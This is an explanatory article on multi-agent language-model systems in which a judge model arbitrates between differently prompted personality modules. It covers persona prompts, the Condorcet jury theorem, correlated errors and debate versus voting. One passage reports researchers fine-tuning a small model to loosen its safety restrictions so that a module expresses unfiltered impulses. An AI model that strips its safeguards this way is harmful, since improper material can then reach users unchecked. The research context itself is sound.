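# Language-model systems in which a judge arbitrates between personality modules

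## How a request passes from the modules to the judge to the user

Most chatbots use one language model, but some systems use several to answer each message. Each model, or each differently instructed copy of one model, writes its own answer. Another model then reads these answers and settles on one, so the user seems to be talking to a single character. The multi-agent version of xAI's Grok is a commercial example, and hobbyists have published many smaller ones. Designers often give the answering models contrasting personalities, such as blunt and kind, in the hope that their disagreement will improve the final answer.

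### The parts

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, the software randomly picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This random picking, called sampling, is why one question can get two different answers on two runs. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero the software always picks the most likely fragment, and higher values increase the chance of picking unlikely ones. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), one of the first papers on debating models, used a temperature of zero. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), which studies how models' tendency to agree with one another affects their debates, fixed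 it at 0.7. If the modules are copies of one model and the temperature is zero, two copies with identical instructions write essentially the same draft, so any difference between drafts has to come from the instructions.

Those instructions are usually in a system prompt, which the developer places before the user's message and the user normally does not see. A system prompt is the easiest way to give a model a character, and it can be very short. *MASPRM* (2025), a paper on scoring the intermediate steps of multi-agent systems, includes a debate between an Angel and a Devil. Their prompts give them little character beyond describing the Angel as a "helpful debater" and the Devil as a "skeptical debater" who should challenge assumptions.

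A module is one language model, or one separately prompted copy of a model, that contributes its own draft or opinion. It is a personality module if its prompt or training gives it a lasting character, such as a sceptic's or a carer's, and a value module if its prompt or training puts one value or ethical theory first. The judge is the model that reads the modules' outputs and decides the final answer. Researchers also use "judge" more broadly. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes "LLM-as-a-judge" as a model that grades other models' work, often for a benchmark or for training, with no user waiting for the result. The persona is the single character and voice that the user meets, regardless of how the system produces the answer.

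### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has a plan to open a café. It will take all of their savings. They paste in the plan and ask for a verdict. Behind the persona sit three modules named Candour, Care and Caution. Write x for the request, M₁ to Mₙ for the modules, p₁ to pₙ for their system prompts, J for the judge, P for the persona and z for the reply. The whole passage is then four lines:

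- Drafting: yᵢ = Mᵢ(pᵢ, x)
- Exchange (optional): yᵢ′ = Mᵢ(pᵢ, x, y₁, …, yₙ)
- Judgement: d = J(x, y₁′, …, yₙ′)
- Reply: z = P(x, d)

If the designer leaves out the exchange, the judge reads the first drafts y₁ to yₙ directly.

At the drafting step, all three modules get the same x. Candour writes that the plan assumes full tables from the first month and loses money at half that, and advises against it. Care asks who else depends on the savings and whether they have agreed. Caution suggests renting a market stall for three months, spending a tenth of the money, and deciding on the takings, which is neither a yes nor a no. The designer has already chosen the number of modules, whether they run on one underlying model or several, and what sets them apart, but must also settle the form of the drafts. Jason Chao's *MAGI* (2026), an open-source program that puts one question to three vendors'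 models at once, requires each to return an answer, its reasoning and a confidence figure in a fixed format. A program can count yeses and noes in that format, but not in three paragraphs of advice about a café.

The exchange lets each module read the others' drafts and revise its own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Two copies of a model were asked how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225, and the other correctly answered 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy corrected its count of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. After another round, it answered 595.

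Several choices hide inside this step:

- The number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly ran two, *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* five.
- The order of speaking. Du's copies all revise at once, whereas the debaters in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* speak in a fixed order, each with the whole history in view.
- Whether modules know whose draft they are reading. Chao's program replaces the models' names with random pseudonyms, so that no model can defer to a famous brand.
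- How much of a module's output travels. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) separates private reasoning from an "argument", and the judge gets only the argument.

The designer also decides how firmly a module holds to its draft. Du and colleagues found their models rather agreeable. On questions with right answers, prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The café example raises a further worry. If Candour softens its draft after reading Care's, the judge receives two versions of the same gentle advice and no blunt one.

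The judge then either returns one draft unchanged (selection) or writes a new answer from several (synthesis). It may score the drafts first. Many published judge prompts allow only selection. The one in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* makes the judge name the agent it agrees with, give that agent's multiple-choice letter, explain briefly and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the judge to "pick the one that is closer" if both candidates are wrong. That instruction assumes there is a correct answer, but the café question has none that anyone could look up on the day the user asks. Selection would also lose useful material here. If the judge returned Caution's draft, Care's question about dependants would be lost, while a synthesis could keep that question and Candour's arithmetic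 alongside the market stall.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking*, the judge checks after each round whether the debaters have reached a solution and stops the debate if they have. If the rounds run out first, the judge extracts an answer from the whole debate history. The judge does not have to be a separate model. In Chao's program, the most confident of the three models writes the synthesis.

The last step turns the decision d into the reply z. In the simplest build, the judge writes in the persona's voice from the start, so z is just d. Otherwise one more model call rewrites d, perhaps as a warm paragraph that begins by advising the user not to sign the lease yet. The designer also decides how much of the drafts the user may see. In *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), users talk directly with several models instead of a single persona. A moderator model assigns roles and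 turns, and running summaries show the agreements and the open questions. With three modules, one round of exchange, a separate judge and a separate persona, the café question takes eight model calls instead of one.

### What the design is easy to confuse with

A mixture-of-experts network is a single language model, not a set of modules with a judge, though the two sound similar. Some of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called "experts", and a learned gate that sends each word fragment through a few of them. The experts exchange numbers within one calculation. They have no characters and write no drafts for a judge to read. A module could itself be a mixture-of-experts model without anyone outside noticing.

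A router also selects among whole models, but it does so before any of them has written a reply. It predicts which model suits the request x and sends x only to that model, so the reply is z = Mₖ(x) for a single k. For example, a router might send the café plan to a model that is good with spreadsheets. The other models don't run, which saves most of the computation but leaves no other replies to compare.

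Some systems divide a task among several models. One model checks the café's rent, another the licensing rules and a third the sales forecast, and a program assembles the parts. You et al. make this distinction for systems that evaluate text. In "collective consensus", agents with different perspectives debate the same matter, while in "task decomposition", each agent gets a distinct subtask. The distinction also applies to personality modules. Candour, Care and Caution all answer the whole of x, so the system needs a judge in case they contradict one another. Real products mix the two patterns freely. For example, a system may send three modules to research separate points before they argue.

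### Where the idea came from

These systems are usually traced to Marvin Minsky, the MIT computer scientist who published *The Society of Mind* in 1986. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) places the theory's origin in Minsky's discussions with Seymour Papert in the early 1970s. The two had been building a robot that copied structures of children's blocks, and they found that no single method of seeing worked well by itself. Minsky proposed a mind made of many small processes called agents, each "mindless by itself", as he put it in his book's *Prologue*. This departed from the conventional view, which Allen Newell had expressed in 1962 when he wrote that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net".

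These systems draw on Minsky more loosely than their frequent citations of him suggest. His agents are about the size of a subroutine. Singh warns against picturing them as a human community, because people are general-purpose and agents are narrow, and he reports that Minsky and Papert thought agents too simple to understand most other agents' languages. Such agents probably couldn't debate each other, and they have no judge. In the *Conflict* section of Minsky's book, a long fight between the agents Builder and Wrecker weakens their common superior, Play-with-Blocks, against its own rivals. MIT's *Glossary of Terms* gives the general rule, called the Principle of Non-Compromise, that other agents take control if a conflict lasts. If a system followed this rule, a deadlock between Candour and Care would make it drop the café request and turn to something else. An abandoned book draft from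 the 1970s, which Singh quotes, is closer to today's designs. It describes "sub-persons" that interact inside the mind, some of which are there to censor the others.

Hobby builders more often cite *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, a Japanese animated series that began in 1995. In the series, the MAGI are three linked computers called Melchior, Balthasar and Casper. Their inventor, Naoko Akagi, copied her personality into them as a scientist, as a mother and as a woman. They consult one another and decide by majority vote, without a judge. A ChatGPT version that Ecosyste.ms lists as *MAGI* was online by October 2023. In *Plural Viewpoints*, the developer nishio replaced the three sides of Akagi with three political ideologies. 0arch-io's *MAGI* runs three open-source models on the user's own machine as a council for indecisive people. Chao took only the look of his program from the series. Its procedure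 comes from parliamentary committees and from the European Court of Human Rights, where one judge drafts the opinion and dissenters record theirs separately.

Research on the method with language models dates from May 2023, when two papers appeared within weeks of each other. Du and colleagues, who cited Minsky, used copies of one model with no characters and no judge. The copies revised their answers until, in almost every case, they agreed. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* used a judge and two debaters resembling characters, an affirmative "devil" and a negative "angel" instructed to disagree with it. This design was meant to address a fault the paper called degeneration of thought, in which a model that reviews its own answer tends to hold to it more firmly, right or wrong, so the correction has to come from another speaker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further step,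 ChatEval, in which debaters with diverse roles assessed texts.

### What designers hope to gain

The oldest hope for these systems is that they will make fewer errors, and it is the only one with much numerical evidence. Du and colleagues ran three copies of ChatGPT for two rounds on sums with six two-digit numbers. A single copy got 67.0% right, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On school mathematics problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, with error margins of about four points, so the difference between vote and debate there could be noise. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the debate still ended on the right one. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* reports that debate raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 26% to 37% on 200 trick arithmetic questions, while GPT-4 alone scored 51%. These models are old, and debate uses more computation than a single answer. *Single-Agent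 LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* found that single agents did better on questions that need several linked steps when both kinds of system had the same token budget. A mathematical analysis that treats debate as a martingale, a process with no expected drift towards the truth, raises a similar doubt about what debate adds to a vote.

Other designers want balance between values. A single model that leans towards kindness will do so every time, whereas a system with a module for each value also includes the others. The package description of Chao's *MAGI* presents the program as a tool for "complex moral, ethical, and practical questions". nishio declares a consensus only when all three ideologies agree, and a "weak consensus" when some are neutral. Balance cannot be scored the way arithmetic can. A judge that favours cautious answers can also undo whatever balance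 the modules' drafts had.

The third hope is disagreement that people can inspect. Three drafts can show that a slightly different prompt would have produced the opposite advice, which a single model's reply would not reveal. Chao values this more than the verdict. He observes that most multi-agent research uses tasks with a known correct answer, and he built his program for contested questions, where the record of dissent is the main output. A single persona makes this harder because it is meant to present one view, so the designer has to preserve the dissent deliberately and choose who writes it up. In Chao's program the least confident model writes the minority report, which can give the job to a model that voted with the majority. In a screenshot of one yes-or-no vote, GPT 5.4 Nano voted no with 66% confidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 no with 72%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite yes with 90%. On those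 figures, Gemini would write the synthesis despite being outvoted, and GPT would write the dissent despite being in the majority.

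## How the modules are made different from one another

Chao's *MAGI* gets disagreement by using models from three vendors. A designer with only one model can still make several modules by giving each copy its own prompt, memory or training. These methods differ a great deal in cost. How different they make the modules is harder to judge, because two modules can sound nothing alike and still make the same mistakes.

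### Persona prompts

Giving each module a different persona prompt is the method that takes the fewest resources. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) used prompts for 31 characters, including a literary critic, a taxi driver, a pirate and a professional footballer. Each character had to decide which of two stories was more similar to a third.

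Personality psychology offers a more systematic way to write such prompts. Its "Big Five" model describes a person by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) set their agents' agreeableness using seven pairs of opposite adjectives, such as cold and warm, and a nine-level scale of intensity. At the second-lowest level, the prompt tells the model that it is "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and likewise for the other four pairs.

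A model can also write the personalities. In Pool of Experts, one copy of a model plays a psychologist and writes a personality profile for each of the other copies, including the one that makes the final decision. Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of these profiles with thirteen models and examined their language in *Identity by Design?*, but did not test whether the profiles improved any answers. When the prompt left the psychologist's gender open, the profiles still leaned female across models and roles, as classified by a language model. Designers who have a model write the profiles may therefore get traits they did not ask for.

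A persona prompt needs no training, and the designer can change it in a minute. But the model has to process it again on every call, so a long prompt makes each module more expensive to run. The character that the vendor trained into the model can also limit the prompt's effect. Keluskar and colleagues found that asking for less agreeableness had large effects, while asking for more usually changed little, probably because vendors already train their models to cooperate.

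### Memory, emotional state and fine-tuning

*Modeling Layered Consciousness with Multi-Agent Large Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a "psychodynamic" prototype that combines several methods and follows Sigmund Freud's division of the mind. A self-awareness module reasons calmly, a preconsciousness module expresses worry about what other people will think, and an unconsciousness module blurts out impulses and buried feelings. At first, all three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and differed only in their prompts, which describe each module's task and temperament. The self-awareness prompt also includes eight sample utterances and tells the module not to copy another speaker's tone. Such copying could gradually make the three characters sound the same.

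The modules take turns discussing a situation, such as a parent whose son has locked the car. In place of a judge, the system checks after each turn whether the modules agree sufficiently. Once they do, it produces a single reply with an emotion attached, in this case a frustrated "I can't believe this!"

The modules also draw on a written description of the person they represent. It has a fixed part for biography, such as age, education and formative memories, and a flexible part for recent events, current needs and feelings. The researchers tried writing the needs as numbers, short labels and ordinary sentences, and sentences worked best. Because all the modules share the description, it makes the persona more specific but doesn't make the modules differ from one another. To make them differ, a designer could give each module its own description. In the café example, Caution's might list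 every plan of the user's that went wrong, and Care's might list the family's names.

Such a state requires no training, but it lengthens every prompt, and a program has to update it. Kim and colleagues wrote the needs in advance, in eight combinations, so their experiment can't show how a module's mood would hold up over weeks of real conversation.

The unconsciousness module first ran on GPT-4o, whose safety training kept suppressing the angry, contradictory or improper things the module was supposed to express. The researchers therefore replaced GPT-4o in this role with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on 14,804 emotionally intense examples from a public collection of 24,850 conversations. They used LoRA, which saves a lot of computing power by leaving the model's original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional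 ones. In a scene about a prank, the GPT-4o module had reflected on respect and the value of time, while the fine-tuned module began its response with "This is stupid!"

Fine-tuning a module takes far more effort than writing a prompt, because someone has to collect and label examples, train the model on graphics processors, and find somewhere to run it. In this case, the researchers also used fine-tuning to loosen the model's restrictions so that the module would respond freely, which means the other modules have to keep unsuitable material out of the reply. Other researchers have trained modules on single moral values.

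Kim and colleagues compared the GPT-4o baseline with the version that used the fine-tuned model. GPT-4o was also the evaluator, and it answered ten questions about which version was better, such as which had the more natural flow of thought. Each version produced five dialogues for each of two characters, and GPT-4o judged each comparison five times, for a total of 50 judgements per question. It chose the fine-tuned version 71.4% of the time. In a second test, where both versions also received the needs and feelings, it chose the fine-tuned version 71.2% of the time, and the scores varied less.

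This is weak evidence. No outside person rated the dialogues, and 50 judgements of ten dialogues per version are far from 50 independent observations. Models tend to rate their own writing higher, but that bias would have helped the GPT-4o version, so it probably doesn't explain the result. More seriously, the questions reward emotional depth, which the training examples supplied. The comparison also changed the model and its training together, so Llama without the extra training might have done as well. Because both versions had three modules, the experiment can't show whether three modules are better than one.

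### A critic behind the speaker

Magee, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *The Drama Machine*, borrowed from Freud differently. Their system has an Ego, which talks to the user through a Discord bot, and a Superego, a second model that runs in the background and comments at set intervals on the Ego's conversation with the user. The Ego still writes every reply, so the system has a critic but no judge. It also needs fewer model calls, since the Superego runs only once every few turns, whereas three modules with a judge need at least four calls for every message.

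The researchers wanted characters who change during a conversation. They argue that a list of traits produces a static character, and that characters in drama develop through conflict. They ran two scenarios, an interview and a detective story, with and without the Superego, and compared the scripts. In their reading, the Superego made the characters more nuanced and adaptive. They call the work exploratory, which is fair, because two runs of the same scene can differ by chance, and a close reading of a few short plays can't show whether the Superego caused the differences.

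### Different base models

The remaining method is to run each module on a different base model. The modules then differ in their training data and their vendors' choices, even if their prompts are identical. The drawbacks are mostly practical, since the builder has to manage several vendors' prices and outages or, on a home machine, find memory for several models.

Modules on different models will also differ in ability. In the story task, the characters used by Upravitelev and colleagues averaged 71.9% accuracy on Google's Gemma 3 27B but only 57.0% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A simple vote counts answers from either model equally. Methods of making modules different can also be combined. Upravitelev and colleagues ran all 31 characters on each of three models to get 93 votes.

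### What disagreeable characters do to a team's work

A prompt can change how a module talks without changing how well it works. Keluskar and colleagues tested this with teams of three agents that wrote computer games, teams of five that developed research ideas, and buyer-seller pairs that bargained over consumer products. In most experiments, every agent on a team had the same personality.

The researchers sorted the agents' messages into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements of what a teammate had said, then computed the share that were not acknowledgements. In the coding teams, the disagreeable prompt raised this share from 44% to 93% for GPT-4o and from 77% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. Disagreements rose from almost none to about half of all messages for GPT-4o, Claude and Grok-3. DeepSeek V3.1 agents reached a similar share of non-acknowledgements by making more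 suggestions and rarely taking up one another's.

The adjectives in this prompt describe someone unpleasant as well as disagreeable, so the researchers also tried a neutrally worded version, which called the agent "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. Each table cell gives results for the ordinary, disagreeable and neutrally worded teams, in that order. A language model decided whether a team had reached its milestones, which are intermediate goals.

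| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargains agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 / 9.5 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 3.5 / 8.9 | 37% / 1% / 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 / 12.4 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.8 / 12.8 | 31% / 0% / 10% |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 / 10.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 11.8 / 12.4 | no bargains in any version |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 / 8.8 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.8 / 6.1 | 18% / 0% / 7% |

In coding, only Grok-3's drop under the disagreeable prompt was statistically significant. In research, three of the four models did much worse, and bargaining collapsed. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to what the team has to deliver. Code has to follow the programming language's rules however rudely the team members speak to each other, while a research proposal has no such rules. Advice about a café is more like the research proposal. Claude's research teams were unaffected, however, so the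 explanation doesn't cover every model.

Disagreeable GPT-4o agents still took part in the bargaining, moving from their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the usual 95%, but they almost never accepted a deal. The friendly prompt's one clear effect was to raise agreement rates in bargaining, from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 60% for Claude.

The result for the neutral wording is probably the most useful one for anyone writing a prompt for a module like Candour. GPT-4o and Grok-3 produced no disagreements under it, and DeepSeek produced few, even though the wording reads like a good description of a blunt adviser. A designer who describes a sceptic politely may get a module that never objects. Insulting adjectives do produce objections, but also a good deal of unwanted hostility.

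A system with one sceptic is closer to a pilot in which a single disagreeable agent joined an otherwise ordinary team. The researchers recommend putting this agent first. With GPT-4o on the research task, the team reached 9.7 milestones when the disagreeable agent came first and 4.2 when it came second. They add that a team whose challenger goes first can match or slightly beat an ordinary team, but in their own milestone counts every placement scored below the ordinary team, for all three models and on both tasks. By the same counts, one disagreeable agent going first did less harm than a whole team of them.

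None of these teams had a judge, which might have thrown out a hostile draft before it did any damage. Their results also don't settle whether mixing personalities helps. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) describes a team by Zhang and colleagues with five agents, one for each Big Five trait. Zhang and colleagues reported large gains in reasoning, but they did not check that the agents showed the traits, so something else about the team may have produced the gains.

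### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for consulting several modules goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of n modules is right with probability p. Suppose also that they answer independently, so that one module's mistake tells you nothing about another's. For odd n, the majority is right with probability

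P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k modules from n. The theorem states that if p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as n grows.

If three modules are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such modules, the probabilities of five, four and three being right are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. But if each of three modules is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one module alone.

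These figures average over close and unanimous votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right when it wins by d votes as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). With three modules that are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote is right 92.7% of the time. A two-to-one vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single module, so all of the gain comes from questions on which the three agree.

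*Bridging Dependence* (2026) says the original theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, don't influence one another, and each pick one of two options. The café question breaks at least two of these conditions, because it has more than two reasonable answers and any exchange of drafts lets the modules influence each other. Free-text advice is an extreme case of a problem described in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025): when there are many possible answers, such as a hundred or more diagnoses, votes scatter and a majority may never form.

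### How correlation reduces the number of modules

Independence is the assumption that language models violate most seriously. Write ρ for the average correlation between two modules' errors. It is 0 if the modules fail independently and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among n modules as

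p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent modules, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent modules that would be as steady as the correlated ones:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the effective number of modules, m. Five modules with ρ = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

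The majority's accuracy depends on how the modules' errors overlap, so it can't be read off the effective number alone. Suppose, for example, that all five modules give the same answer on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, and that each module is right 70% of the time in both cases. The correlation between any two is then 0.6. The majority is right with probability 0.6 × 0.700 + 0.4 × 0.837, or 75.5%. This is less than 6 points better than a single module, whereas Condorcet's formula, which assumes independence, gives a gain of almost 14 points.

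### How often different models share their mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions and compared each pair of models on the questions both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

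Shared companies and architectures explain part of this agreement. In the larger set, coming from the same company raised the agreement rate by 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points, with the other measured factors held constant. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading all the modules should therefore reduce errors, but the remaining errors will tend to be more alike across modules.

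Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. Kohli calls the models judges, but each one only casts a vote, as a module would. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy, but the panel reached 72.0%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time.

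Choosing models from different families barely helped. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most similar pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

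Ambiguous items, where an "error" may just be a minority reading, account for only some of the effect. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7. Kohli also used the spread of the human answers to estimate that panels of ten people would count as four to six independent voters.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system that is closer to modules with fixed roles. Two modules proposed findings about a claim, a third audited them, and a program worked out the verdict. Replacing the auditor with a model from another family did not make the verdicts more reliable, or more independent of the verdicts a single model reached from the same evidence.

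If a vendor's name is a poor guide, a designer needs another sign that two modules will fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how far apart each pair of models was in two ways. The first compared what the answers meant. The second used a file-compression program, which saves more space when it compresses two texts together if they share patterns, with a correction for texts that merely use the same characters equally often. They then counted how often the models made the same mistakes on ten separate benchmarks.

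Once Tieman and Markou allowed for the models' ability, models with more distant patterns shared fewer mistakes, while distance in meaning had no clear relation to shared mistakes. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 among the pairs closest in patterns and 0.086 among the most distant. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after allowing for meaning and ability, but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. This should concern anyone who judges a set of personality modules by reading their drafts. Candour's "no" and Care's question about dependants mean very different things, but that is poor evidence that the two modules would miss different problems. However, Tieman and Markou compared whole models, so applying their result to personas on one model is a guess.

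### Many personas on one model, or many models

The errors of different personas are also correlated. Upravitelev and colleagues divided their characters into 18 with a professional way of reading, such as a postcolonial critic, and 13 everyday people. The average error correlation was 0.39 among the professionals and 0.46 among the everyday people. By the formula, the 18 professionals count as about 2.4 independent voters and the 13 everyday people as about 2.0. The professionals were slightly less accurate individually, but their vote was slightly more accurate, at 76.0% against 75.3%, a difference of one or two answers on 200 questions.

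For comparison, two other experiments measured how often models make the same errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) set up one model in three ways to classify speakers in recordings of council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were unique to it, and the rest were shared with at least one other version. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to fifteen models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares each majority vote with its most accurate member. The tasks differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

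| Voters | Best single voter | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 set-ups of one model (*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*) | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 31 personas on Qwen3 14B (Upravitelev and colleagues) | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| 31 personas on Gemma 3 27B (same study) | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| The same personas on three models, 93 votes (same study) | 74.5% | 75.8% |
| 9 models, first set of sentence pairs (Kohli) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
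| 9 models, second set of sentence pairs (same study) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| 15 models, legal questions (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The council-meeting classifiers would have reached 94.3% if their errors had been independent, so correlation took away most of the possible gain. On two of the tasks, the mixed models' vote fell more than six points below the best model, because weaker models that made similar mistakes outvoted it. But a builder needs a set of questions with known answers to find out which model is best. A builder who has such a set might do better to run the strongest model alone, or to merge several drafts from it, as a method called Self-MoA does.

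The 93 votes across three models beat the best 31 votes on one model by 1.3 points but took three times as many calls. None of these votes used copies without a persona, so some of the gain from the personas may just come from asking repeatedly. In the fact-checking study, Pavlíček and colleagues asked one small model five times without personas, with the evidence in a different order each time. The vote was right on 196 of 300 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading.

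Selecting personas carefully didn't help Upravitelev and colleagues. They searched 31 personas for the best group of eight, and the group they found scored 82.0% on the questions used for the search. On 400 new questions it scored 70.5%, almost the same as all 31 personas together.

Direct comparisons of the two approaches have produced conflicting results. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) compared voting among one model's answers to different wordings of a question with voting among different models' answers. Voting across wordings mostly nearly matched or beat the best single wording, whereas voting across models mostly scored between the best and worst models.

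*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports more favourable results for mixing. It compares identical agents with agents that differ in persona, model or both, using three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and the same number of calls. It reports that diverse teams consistently did better than larger teams of identical agents, and that fewer than sixteen diverse agents could match sixteen identical ones. This may be partly because the models were similar in size, since a vote loses less accuracy when no member is much weaker than the others.

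The model's strength may also matter. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on when a model should decline to answer. Weaker models gained more from other models' feedback than from their own feedback in another persona, while the strongest model tested gained more from its own.

The task a prompt gives a module may matter more than the module's temperament. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared twelve different proof-checking prompts on one model with the best single prompt repeated twelve times. The different prompts gave more accurate and more consistent results for the same number of calls. Each directed the model to a different aspect of the proof, and the votes were less correlated. Merging all twelve into one long prompt did only about as well as the basic prompt.

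If this carries over to advice, Candour should have its own job, such as redoing the café's arithmetic, as well as a blunt manner. Care could look for people the plan affects, and Caution could look for ways to limit the loss. These differences would also matter if the modules exchanged drafts, because researchers have found that identical copies gain nothing from deliberating with each other. No experiment described here measured shared blind spots in personal or moral advice, where errors are much harder to define.

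A judge may be able to outperform a vote even when the modules are strongly correlated. On the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right 98.4% of the time, while their vote was right 84.3% of the time. A judge that could recognise the correct draft would recover much of that difference. How often at least one model is right means little for yes-or-no questions, because whenever two models disagree, one of them must be right.

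## What debate between the modules adds to a simple vote

A simple vote can outperform a single module if the modules don't all fail on the same questions. Debate, in which the modules read and answer each other's drafts, requires more model calls and much more reading. Early papers reported that the exchange was worth the extra computation. Most later researchers who compared debate with an equally large vote found little or no advantage.

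### Who reads whom

In a simultaneous debate, every module first writes a draft alone. In each later round, it reads all the drafts from the previous round, but none from the current one, and writes a new draft. After the last round, a program counts the answers. Du and colleagues used this protocol in 2023. Five modules that debate for two rounds after their opening drafts make 15 calls, and in ten of those calls a module also reads four drafts by other modules.

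In a round-robin debate, the modules speak one at a time and see everything said so far. If Candour speaks first about the café plan, Care can answer Candour, and Caution can answer both. Later speakers have more arguments to consider, and the first speaker can steer the rest of the debate, so some designers randomize the speaking order in each round.

In a sparse debate, each module reads only some of the other modules' drafts. If five modules form a ring and each reads only its two neighbours' drafts, the total number of drafts read per round falls from twenty to ten. Good arguments and mistakes then both take two rounds to reach every module.

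In a centralised debate, one agent collects the other agents' responses in each round and uses them to write the updated answer. This protocol is the closest to a judge that writes a synthesis, though a judge usually acts only once, at the end.

### Five copies on seven benchmarks

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the simultaneous, sparse and centralised debate protocols with a plain vote, using five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. It tested them on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, school mathematics problems, medical exam questions, formal logic, choosing a plausible continuation of a text, common sense, and picking the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. The vote counted the copies' opening answers. The table shows results for debates that ran for two rounds after those answers.

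| Method | Qwen, sums | Qwen, medicine | Qwen, all seven | Llama, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.4% | 78.7% | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Simultaneous debate | 76.0% | 80.5% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Sparse debate | 84.0% | 80.5% | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate | 43.0% | 81.6% | 65.5% | 60.9% |
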